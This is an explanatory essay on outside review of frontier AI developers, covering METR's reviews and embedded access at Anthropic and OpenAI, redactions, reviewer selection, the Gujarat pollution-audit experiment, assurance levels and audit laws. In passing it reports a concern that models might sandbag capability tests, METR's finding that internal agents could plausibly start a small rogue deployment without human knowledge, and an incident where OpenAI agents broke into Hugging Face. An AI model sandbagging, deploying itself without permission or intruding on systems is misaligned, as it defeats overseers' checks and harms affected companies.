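METR distinguishes these reviews from assessments. In a review, the developer presents its evidence and reasoning, and METR criticises them. In an assessment, the outside group decides which dangers to consider, gathers evidence and builds its own case for how large the risk is. METR tried an assessment in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered AI agents used inside four companies.

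A review is usually quicker, because the developer has already done much of the work. METR had a draft of its Opus 4.6 review ready two weeks after it received the report. A review can also improve the developer's thinking, as the question about the chain of thought did. But the developer's choices limit what the reviewers examine. For example, METR did not review the February risk report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a post on the blog thezvi, Zvi (2026) calls it odd that Anthropic's August report leaves cyberattacks out of its main list of threats. Someone who reviewed that report only as written could check every step without estimating the risk of a cyberattack.

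In practice the two approaches overlap. Barrett and colleagues set out to review an argument, but they also built their own list of risk pathways, and they recommend that other reviewers make their own before reading the developer's. Safety assessors in older industries may do the same with hazards, since people who have read someone else's list find it harder to think of what is missing. METR also made its own assessment whenever it judged whether a conclusion was true. It rejected Anthropic's argument in May and could still accept the conclusion only because it had evidence from outside the report.

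That evidence was not completely independent either. METR's tests of what Opus 4.6 could do would be misleading if the model had recognised them and deliberately done badly. METR had raised a similar doubt about Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour. Public use is a better safeguard, because a model would have to hide an ability from a very large number of people trying to use it.

By late October 2026, METR's *Featured Research* listed no review of an Anthropic risk report after the one in May. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an outside review of the August report, but Zvi noted that it had not.

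## What reviewers may see and what they may publish

A reviewer who signs a confidentiality agreement can check parts of a safety case that other outsiders never see. But the public reads only the reviewer's report, and developers usually keep the right to redact specified information from it. On 5 November 2026, METR published a study of Anthropic from which the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. By then, AI companies and reviewers had been arguing for weeks about what such reports could contain.

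### How secrecy moves trust to the reviewer

If a developer publishes the logs of 200 test attempts, anyone who can read them can count the successes. This also helps people who can't read logs, because someone else would probably notice if the reviewer had miscounted. If one reviewer sees the logs in private, everyone else has to trust that the developer handed over all of them, that the reviewer read them properly and that the report describes them fairly. The report's reasoning may still be public, but its readers can't check the steps that depend on the logs.

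The developer's choice of what to remove can also mislead readers. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 models are dangerous, and that a reviewer finds alarming evidence about 160 of them and, by mistake, about 80 of the 800 safe ones. If a report contains no alarming evidence, the chance that its model is dangerous is then about 5 per cent (40 out of 760). If developers secretly delete the alarming evidence from half of the reports that contain it, another 80 dangerous models and 40 safe ones will have reports that look clean, and the chance rises to about 14 per cent (120 out of 880).

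Letting reviewers disclose redactions solves much of this problem. If they can state that something important is missing, the chance of danger is again only 5 per cent when a report has no such statement, and two in three when it has one. The two-in-three figure assumes that developers delete only bad news. If developers also remove harmless trade secrets from most reports, most reports will include the statement and readers will learn little from it.

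### METR's study of research speed at Anthropic

METR wanted to find out how much Anthropic's models were speeding up Anthropic's research. In May, METR had criticised Anthropic for relying on a survey of 16 employees to answer a related question. This time METR gathered evidence itself, working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

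The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of what it saw. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.) METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency and computing use, staff surveys, figures for spending on AI agents, and internal documents about research that models had done on their own. It also interviewed about 15 employees, but the interviews excluded the most sensitive topics by agreement, and Anthropic withheld information in a few cases.

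Two Anthropic researchers, whom METR believed to be the company's best informed on the subject, collected data, did some of the analysis and gave feedback. Their help probably prevented mistakes, but it also means that METR relied on the company it was studying for analysis and feedback as well as raw data.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI,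 again with great uncertainty. If the pace has exactly doubled, each year now brings an extra year of progress at the old rate, and AI accounts for 0.8 of that extra year.

Employees' estimates were far higher. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the best internal model said in informal polls and interviews that it made them, on average, about 12 times as productive. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers and because faster individuals do not make a whole company equally fast. For example, if AI made half of the work on a project 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the project would go only about 1.8 times as fast.

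METR also saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next year. It was not confident about this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail.

METR then sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and to say whether those conclusions depended on anything removed. Among other things, Anthropic removed the analysis of several bottlenecks and the detailed description of METR's data.

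METR's report includes a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss, according to uncutnews.ch's German translation, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. METR says that the table and other notes in the report account for every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, although it could hardly describe some of them without revealing what was redacted.

### What a reader can still check

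With such a table, readers can see which conclusions depend on evidence they can't examine, and trust those conclusions less. They still can't tell whether the hidden evidence was any good. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

The benchmark trend is the easiest part to check. Anthropic had already published a figure of 1.7 in the documentation for its model Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Outsiders can test only the released models. Mowshowitz says one could argue from those alone that progress jumped once, with the model Claude Mythos, and has not otherwise sped up. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on unreleased models with codenames such as "Model 4".

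Readers can also judge some of METR's caveats without access. The index measures tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

The claim about bottlenecks is much harder to check, because a reader who doesn't know which bottlenecks METR examined can't name one it missed. Mowshowitz believes METR is implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. It may do so for the acceleration itself, but METR also said that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret it, so seeing all of it might leave a reader less certain.

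Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His agreement adds a little information, but it would count for more if the conclusion clearly harmed the company. The finding was awkward for Anthropic because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called for the industry to slow down. But Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and rapid progress may attract investors.

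On the same day, METR published a review of one section of Anthropic's August risk report. (METR's website also lists a review of another section, dated 20 October.) METR had compared the public report with a private version and other internal data. It said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Nobody could have discovered this from the public report alone. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, from May, did not cover whether Anthropic was right to leave out non-public evidence.

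The hidden details could also affect what Anthropic has to do next. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, on her reading, the company had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. McCandlish promised a report assessing Anthropic against that policy. Until then, outsiders could read the policy but had few of the facts they needed to apply it.

### METR's pilot with four companies

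METR had tested a different arrangement earlier in the year. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. They also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it hard to shut down.

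METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved the non-public information that METR could use in the public report, which METR wrote next. The companies received a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR considered this better than earlier arrangements, which required it to submit certain evaluation reports for approval.

However, until a company approved the use of its information, it could withdraw without the public knowing it had taken part. The four named companies stayed, but readers can't tell whether another company read its private report, disliked it and withdrew.

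Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR disclosed a redaction only when it judged it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR says the companies removed several interesting details that supported its main claims, and the report does not mark where. This is less worrying than a secret deletion of alarming evidence, because METR had promised to mention redactions that mattered, though readers had to trust its judgement about which ones those were.

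METR acknowledged that it depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this affected how it designed the pilot and how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because it could not firmly defend them and did not need them for the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

Any careful author leaves out weak claims, so METR's omissions would bias its report only if it held claims that flatter the companies to a lower standard. Outsiders can't check that without seeing what METR left out. One reader, commenting under METR's summary, instead sees the omissions as a concession to the companies, and argues that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

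### The dispute over editorial control

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". A few days later OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence". But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed sources in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story published in The Indian Express.

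Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions accurately. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the two main reasons developers want some control. Some information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. McCandlish adds that explaining exactly what drives the acceleration could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about. He also calls this information commercially sensitive, so readers can't tell how much each reason contributed to a particular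 deletion.

The companies also fear that embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer, could take its secrets to rivals. They have discussed having employees watch the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. An observer could discourage staff from speaking frankly, and an exclusivity rule would shrink the already small supply of qualified reviewers. Still, the fear of leaks is reasonable. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believed they had reached no sensitive information.

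Critics reply that trade secrets and safety evidence are often the same information. METR's November study is a good example, because a regulator would want to know what caused the acceleration to judge whether it will continue. On 18 September more than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking that evaluators have full editorial control and disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. The signatories also wanted companies to embed several organisations and let them explain where their conclusions differ. If two teams examined the same secret evidence separately, readers could at least compare their conclusions.

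The Reuters story gives the critics some support. Reporters saw a contract under which an evaluator could not publish confidential information without the company's consent. There was also an earlier dispute over OpenAI's edits to a report on an attack in the summer of 2026, when its AI agents broke into the software company Hugging Face. OpenAI changed the report's structure, tone and emphasis and removed non-public information, according to a summary of the Reuters story in РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*. The researchers said the main conclusions had not changed.

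Outsiders would probably not know if a company had used a strict contract to suppress a finding that its system was dangerous, though this doesn't show that any company has. Trade secrets can justify removing a training method from a report, but it is much harder to see how they could justify changing the report's tone.

Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and wants Congress to see METR's full report. This would let a second body check METR's judgement without giving the details to rivals. The public would still have to rely on other people's word, but not only on METR's.

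### Anthropic's three tiers

METR set out its own conditions on 14 October. It proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and called for transparency about redactions and limits on access, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Each condition prevents a company from weakening a review it cannot veto. Employees may hold back if a manager is listening, a late report may arrive after the developer has released its next model, and undisclosed redactions make a report that finds no problems less reassuring.

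The next day Anthropic announced three tiers of access, with METR in the highest. Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* says Anthropic worries that architecture details could leak because the evaluators may also work for other companies. If there is a strong enough reason to share these details, Anthropic will generally try to do so after an internal review. METR also keeps this team's work from its other researchers, including those who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This protects secrets but also prevents most of METR from checking the team's reasoning.

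Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the company can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, including customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

If those were the only categories, METR could probably have published much of what Anthropic removed from the November study. But McCandlish says that study began earlier and was separate from the embedded evaluations, and Anthropic may treat training and computing details as another category. The first report under the new terms should show how narrow the categories are.

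Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information than METR but have similar publication rights. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. METR did not cover that subject when it reviewed the February report.

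Anthropic therefore keeps the most control over a subject where publishing details could be especially dangerous. The precaution is sensible, but a right to approve the whole report also covers the conclusions, which are less likely to help an attacker. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review.

Anthropic compares the embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that bank examiners report to a regulator with power over the bank, whereas METR can only publish what it finds.

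### OpenAI's agreements

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire that give each assessor the access its project needs. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including problems that the company's tests may have missed. METR can choose its priorities within that run and examine saved versions of the model, records of the model's attempts and reports from monitoring systems.

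Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers but will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz writes on his blog, thezvi, that this looks a lot like contract work.

Under the terms Apollo Research has described, it will publish two reports that cover its methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind the conclusions, but it may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

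Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Suppose an engineer told Apollo that training had once penalised a model for admitting bad intentions. If a training log confirmed this, Apollo could cite the log, subject to redaction. Otherwise it would need OpenAI's attestation. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could tell readers so and explain how this limited its conclusions.

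An advantage of the attestation rule is that OpenAI can't later dismiss an attested statement as one employee's misunderstanding. But the rule also gives the company a say over evidence that exists only in people's memories, which is the kind interviews are most useful for finding.

Mowshowitz praises OpenAI's choice of assessors and is glad the project is happening at all, but he objects that it falls short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. On 12 September Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators with employee-level access. In November OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government, and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz thinks the agreements may satisfy the accord, but he worries that OpenAI is retreating from Altman's stronger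 promise.

He is right that the access is narrower, and this affects what the assessors can find. Someone with a fixed project can test the claims they were asked about, while someone with an employee's access may find a problem nobody thought to mention. However, Apollo Research's own *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed assessments that verify or falsify developers' specific safety claims. For that purpose, six people with the right records may not need to see everything else. OpenAI also describes the agreements as a first phase, so it could still widen the access.

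| Arrangement | What the reviewer may see | Who can block publication | Can the reviewer dispute redactions in public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four companies | Internal models with their unedited reasoning, and non-public information | No company, but each could leave silently or redact its own information | METR could note redactions it considered important |
| METR's November study of Anthropic | Most of the internal data it requested | Nobody could block the overall conclusions, but Anthropic could redact anything non-public | METR could disclose redactions and say whether its findings depended on them |
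| Anthropic, lowest tier (SecureBio) | Material for a narrow investigation | Anthropic | No such right announced |
| Anthropic, middle tier | More information than the lowest tier | Nobody, but Anthropic can redact | Yes |
| Anthropic, highest tier (METR) | Roughly what Anthropic's risk staff see, with three exclusions | Nobody, but Anthropic can redact narrow categories | Yes |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Selected models, training records and staff | OpenAI can request redactions, and its attestation may be needed for what staff say | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

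### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety and alignment, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face. He says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He wrote that "talking to METR was my job", as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI actually fired him because he had warned for months that it was losing its ability to monitor what its agents were thinking.

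Balesni says OpenAI told him that he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking company secrets. He denies sharing any and says the reasons given for the dismissals were a pretext, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Wang said remaining staff learned from the firings that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups.

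OpenAI published its account on 9 October, and Financial Express reprinted it in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three researchers had described in their open letter. It denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns. It did not say what information was involved, because it generally keeps employment matters private.

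Outsiders cannot decide between these accounts, because the evidence that would settle the matter is also confidential. Both sides could be partly right. An employee whose job was to talk to METR might have told it something that OpenAI had not authorised, and OpenAI might have been less forgiving because he was a critic.

Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to pull back from METR. That had not happened by 16 November, when METR was one of the four organisations that signed agreements. But the dismissals could still affect METR's work there, which depends on employees being willing to answer its questions. If they think they could be fired for a frank answer, they may say less, and METR would have no redaction to report.

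## Who chooses, pays and approves the reviewers

A developer can influence a review before it starts by choosing who carries it out. If the developer picks and pays the reviewer, and can hire a different one next time, a favourable report is weaker evidence, even if nothing in it has been redacted.

### What choosing the reviewer does to the odds

In the earlier example, 2,400 of 8,000 safety cases were flawed, and each reviewer approved every sound case and half of the flawed ones. If the developer has to use one reviewer fixed in advance, an approved case has about an 18 per cent chance of being flawed.

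If each developer may try up to three reviewers in private and publish one approval, a flawed case fails only if all three catch the flaw, which happens one time in eight. The other 2,100 flawed cases get an approval along with the 5,600 sound ones, and the chance that an approved case is flawed rises to 27 per cent. With five tries it is over 29 per cent, close to the 30 per cent before any review. If three reviewers all had to approve each case, the chance would be 5 per cent.

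The calculation assumes that the reviewers make their mistakes independently, that readers never hear about the rejections, and that the developer doesn't fix the case between attempts. If every reviewer missed the same flaws, trying three wouldn't help the developer, because they would all give the same answer. The assumption about fixing the case is the least realistic. A developer that repairs a flaw and then asks a second reviewer is using review properly, but an outsider who sees only the final approval can't tell this from trying reviewers until one approves.

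Naming the reviewer before the work begins makes a rejection harder to hide, because outsiders will know to ask why if no report follows. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* appeared on 13 November 2026, about three weeks before the assessment was due to start.

If some reviewers are more lenient than others, a developer can make approval less reliable by choosing the reviewer, without hiding anything. Suppose one reviewer misses 90 per cent of flaws, another 50 per cent and a third 10 per cent. With a reviewer chosen at random, an approved case has an 18 per cent chance of being flawed, as before. If the developer picks the most lenient one, the chance is 28 per cent, even if the developer commissions only one review and publishes it in full.

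Developers could also end up with the most lenient reviewer without looking for one. Suppose each new case has a 30 per cent chance of being flawed, and developers return to the same reviewer after an approval but pick again at random from the three after a rejection. In the long run, the most lenient reviewer reviews about 76 per cent of cases and the strictest about 8 per cent, even though no reviewer has lowered its standards. An approved case then has a 25 per cent chance of being flawed.

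### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a way to remove this conflict of interest in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). In the Indian state of Gujarat, many factories had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each factory chose its auditor and paid the fee.

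The experiment lasted two years and covered 473 factories. About half of them, picked at random, came under new rules:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, so the factory no longer paid them.
- Independent technical staff went back to a random sample of sites and repeated the measurements, which the researchers called back-checks.
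- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the limit for particulate matter, a form of air pollution. The independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which is hard to explain as honest error.

Auditors under the new rules were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The factories then cut their pollution by an average of about 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary), and the worst polluters made most of the reduction. Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more accurately under the new ones. These firms already knew how to measure pollution, so their reports improved because the new rules changed what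 they gained or lost by telling the truth.

The researchers changed the assignment, payment and checking at the same time, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. Central payment alone might achieve little if nobody checked the readings.

### What would carry over to AI

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. Developers or governments could pay into a fund, and someone independent of the developers could decide which reviews to commission. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Anthropic has said it favours "pooled or government sources" in the long term.

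Random assignment requires interchangeable reviewers. Any competent technician with the right equipment can measure the smoke from a chimney. But Goodfire and Apollo Research have different specialities, so choosing between them at random would often send the wrong people. If only two organisations can assess a claim and one of them helped develop the method under review, only the other is left to choose. Random assignment could also send one developer's team to review its closest rival, and developers already resist such reviews because they fear leaks.

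With so few reviewers, randomising what they examine would be more practical. The developer would know who was coming but not which models, training records or employees they would ask about. This would limit another kind of selection, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls "portfolio blindness". A company may have dozens of models in use, including unfinished versions, versions built for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. A reviewer who examines only the best-behaved model can write an accurate report of that model that gives the wrong impression of the company.

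Back-checks would work for some of the evidence, since a second team could rerun a sample of tests or read a sample of the logs. But no instrument measures whether a model would sabotage research, and two competent teams might disagree about that for good reasons. Paying reviewers for accuracy would then mean paying them to agree with whoever did the back-check, which could encourage reviewers to share the back-checkers' blind spots.

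The experiment also depended on a regulator that could penalise a factory for a bad reading, which probably explains why honest reports led to less pollution. Outside reviewers of AI developers can usually only publish what they find.

Nobody has shown that AI reviewers write false reports as the Gujarat auditors did. A reviewer who depended on a developer would be more likely to accept a narrow scope or leave out an awkward finding. A back-check would miss both, because it tests only what the report contains.

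### The reviewers available in 2026

Most of the specialist reviewers are small non-profits. CNBC reports that METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October 2026. It had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, while its contributions for all of 2024 totaled $13.6 million. Vals AI, a company that builds tests of how well models do industry-specific work, grew from eight employees to about 30 during the year and raised $40 million.

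Outside reviews are now limited more by a shortage of people than of money. Apollo Research's project at OpenAI takes up to 24 person-months. An organisation of 50 people could complete at most 25 projects of that size a year, even if its staff didn't also have to design tests, raise funds and investigate incidents. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes him as saying that a role missing from the audit team "can't be audited".

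Some tests are expensive even with the right people to run them. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes a tester who wanted to test whether models could exploit unpublished software weaknesses. To do this responsibly, he said, his team would have to buy them at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. One AI company told him that its model could instead look for new ones on the open internet.

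Reviewers have different rules about developers' money. METR accepts no payment for assessing risks, but developers give it access to models and free tokens, the units companies use to measure and charge for use. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that donations fund METR's work. METR therefore has no fee to lose if it criticises a company, but it could lose the access that much of its research requires.

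Transluce is also taking no payment for its six-week pilot at OpenAI. OpenAI provides the computing power, devices and workspace. It must also approve each member of the team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are sensible reasons to reject someone, but OpenAI could also use this power to keep out a particularly critical reviewer. Transluce promises to disclose which access requests OpenAI declined, and a count of the people OpenAI rejected would be just as useful.

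Anthropic is directly paying one of its reviewers, Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty's staff will test Anthropic's safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. Anthropic disclosed the payment and justified it by the urgency of the work. A large firm's size doesn't make it independent. With many other clients, it can survive losing one more easily than a small firm, but it may also hope to sell the developer other services.

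Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that independence also depends on whether an auditor's business would "dry up" after an unfavourable report. A donor-funded reviewer has a similar problem if its donors are friendly with a developer or hold shares in it. Readers therefore need to know who the donors are, even if none of them is a developer.

Reviewers and developers have other ties too. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and *Frontier AI Auditing*'s lead author, Miles Brundage, both used to work at OpenAI. Former employees know how a developer works and where problems may be hidden, but they may also share its assumptions or have friends there. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists several earlier projects with OpenAI, including a stress test of OpenAI's anti-scheming training. Apollo therefore knows the subject of its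 new assessment well but has a stake in some of the earlier work.

Chiodo worries that reviewers who work inside a developer will make friends with the staff and find it harder to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, a law professor who directs a consultancy, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both may earn money from advising or auditing companies, which would give them an interest in how the market develops. Their concern is still plausible, though Chiodo also says that auditors need access to people above all, which requires spending time with them.

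Organisations could rotate their embedded staff, or make people wait before moving between a developer and a reviewer. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols. But rotation and waiting periods shrink an already small pool of reviewers, and barring everyone who has recently worked for a developer may exclude most of the people who know how to train a large model.

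### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale for rating how much an audit covered and how far it relied on the company's own claims. Six of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, so they helped design a system that could bring their employers more work. The paper says its authors do not necessarily endorse every claim and do not speak for their organisations.

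| AI Assurance Level | Length | Who audits | Rules on independence | What the auditors take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One organisation or a small team | Ordinary disclosure of conflicts | Most of what the company tells them |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Accredited organisations, with specialists if needed | Cooling-off periods, varied sources of income, published terms | The samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving them |
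| 3, high | Several years | Several accredited auditors, watched by an oversight body | The company may not be the source of payment | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Accredited auditors, probably with government involvement | Several teams with nothing in common that could mislead them all | Nobody has invented a completely new way to evade the checks |

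At level 1, an auditor might test a model for three weeks and report no sign that it could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests, examines most or all of its safety case, and checks that the model under review is the one the company uses. Level 3 gives auditors access to everything and lets them pursue any concern. Level 4 is meant to satisfy people who assume the company is trying to cheat, such as rival governments checking a treaty.

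Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as the next goal for the most advanced developers. They estimated in January 2026 that level 2 could be ready by mid-2026, and that levels 3 and 4 might be possible in 2027 with enough investment. They put the cost at roughly $300,000 to $600,000 for level 1, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million a year for the higher levels, but stress that these figures are very uncertain.

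The November agreements don't fit into one level. Transluce will spend only six weeks at OpenAI, which is typical of level 1, but it can read safety case documents and the models' unedited reasoning. Rating an audit with a single number may therefore obscure that it is deep in one respect and shallow in another.

The scale also postpones the change made in Gujarat, where central payment replaced payment by the audited company. Developers can keep paying their auditors until level 3, which is not yet feasible. At level 2, an auditor must have other sources of income, but the company it examines can still be one of its clients. The paper calls for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors, and for standard contracts that would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

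A company's board and executives would receive the full report, as would regulators in some cases. The public would receive a summary or a redacted version that states the level, the scope and the reasons for the conclusions. Each conclusion would come with the conditions under which it held, and would lapse automatically if the company changed something important.

### Laws and voluntary commitments

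The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, defines who counts as a reviewer in more detail than most documents do. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to have independent evaluators test their models for the most serious risks, as well as testing the models themselves. Evaluators must know the risk, have experience testing models, keep information secure and agree to protect commercial secrets.

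The developer appoints the evaluators but has to explain its choice to the EU's AI Office. The office also receives any reports the evaluators have made available. The public may get only a summary of the developer's own report, and only if publishing it helps to assess or reduce the risks.

The code lets a developer go without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is as safe as one that has already gone through the process. The second is when the developer looked for qualified people early enough and couldn't appoint any, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The code gives a public call lasting 20 working days as an example of a proper search. This second exception is reasonable when nobody is available, but it makes the requirement weakest for the risks that the fewest people understand.

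The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is much vaguer. Six companies agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The reviewer assesses whether the company's safety controls work, and an independent committee of the company's board oversees the findings and the company's response. Each company chooses its own reviewer, and no law requires it to keep the agreement.

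Avani Desai, whose company Schellman sells AI assurance, points out that the Accord doesn't define who qualifies as a reviewer, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with very different reviews. For example, one might hire a firm that had helped to design the controls it was assessing. She recommends accreditation. Her firm is already accredited, so stricter rules could help it win business. But she describes the gap correctly, and the calculation about lenient reviewers shows why the gap matters.

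California has started to approve reviewers itself. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that both Anthropic and OpenAI supported. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer announced the company's endorsement in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). According to that post, SB 813 sets up a process for designating qualified, independent organisations that can assess AI risks, and AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register and sets rules on their independence, transparency and accountability.

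Registration shows the public who is working as an auditor and gives the state a way to enforce its rules. Designation means that someone has also judged an organisation competent. Neither by itself determines which reviewer examines which developer.

OpenAI would prefer a federal law that requires independent assessments, with the same standards everywhere for reviewers' qualifications, security and access. Until then, it wants states to adopt similar rules that Congress could later copy. It has supported Illinois's SB 315 and the independent audits in a frontier safety bill that Massachusetts is considering.

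In July, Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress. A central part of the bill concerns independent verification organisations, which the policy non-profit Fathom had proposed a year earlier. Under Fathom's proposal, the government would license private organisations to test whether AI companies meet set safety criteria. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that without government oversight, reviewers will depend on the big developers for revenue and start "rubber-stamping stuff". Fathom helped to draft the bill, so he is defending his own organisation's idea. But licensing could discourage rubber-stamping if reviewers that approved everything could lose their licences.

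A law that requires audits can also achieve very little. In 2021 New York City passed a law requiring audits of automated hiring tools. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* says the law was probably too narrow to change what employers did. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues looked for audit reports from 391 employers and found them for only 18. Most of the others may not have broken the law, because employers had wide discretion to decide whether it applied to their tools. If a law required audits of "frontier" models but let developers decide which of their models counted, they could avoid audits in a similar way.

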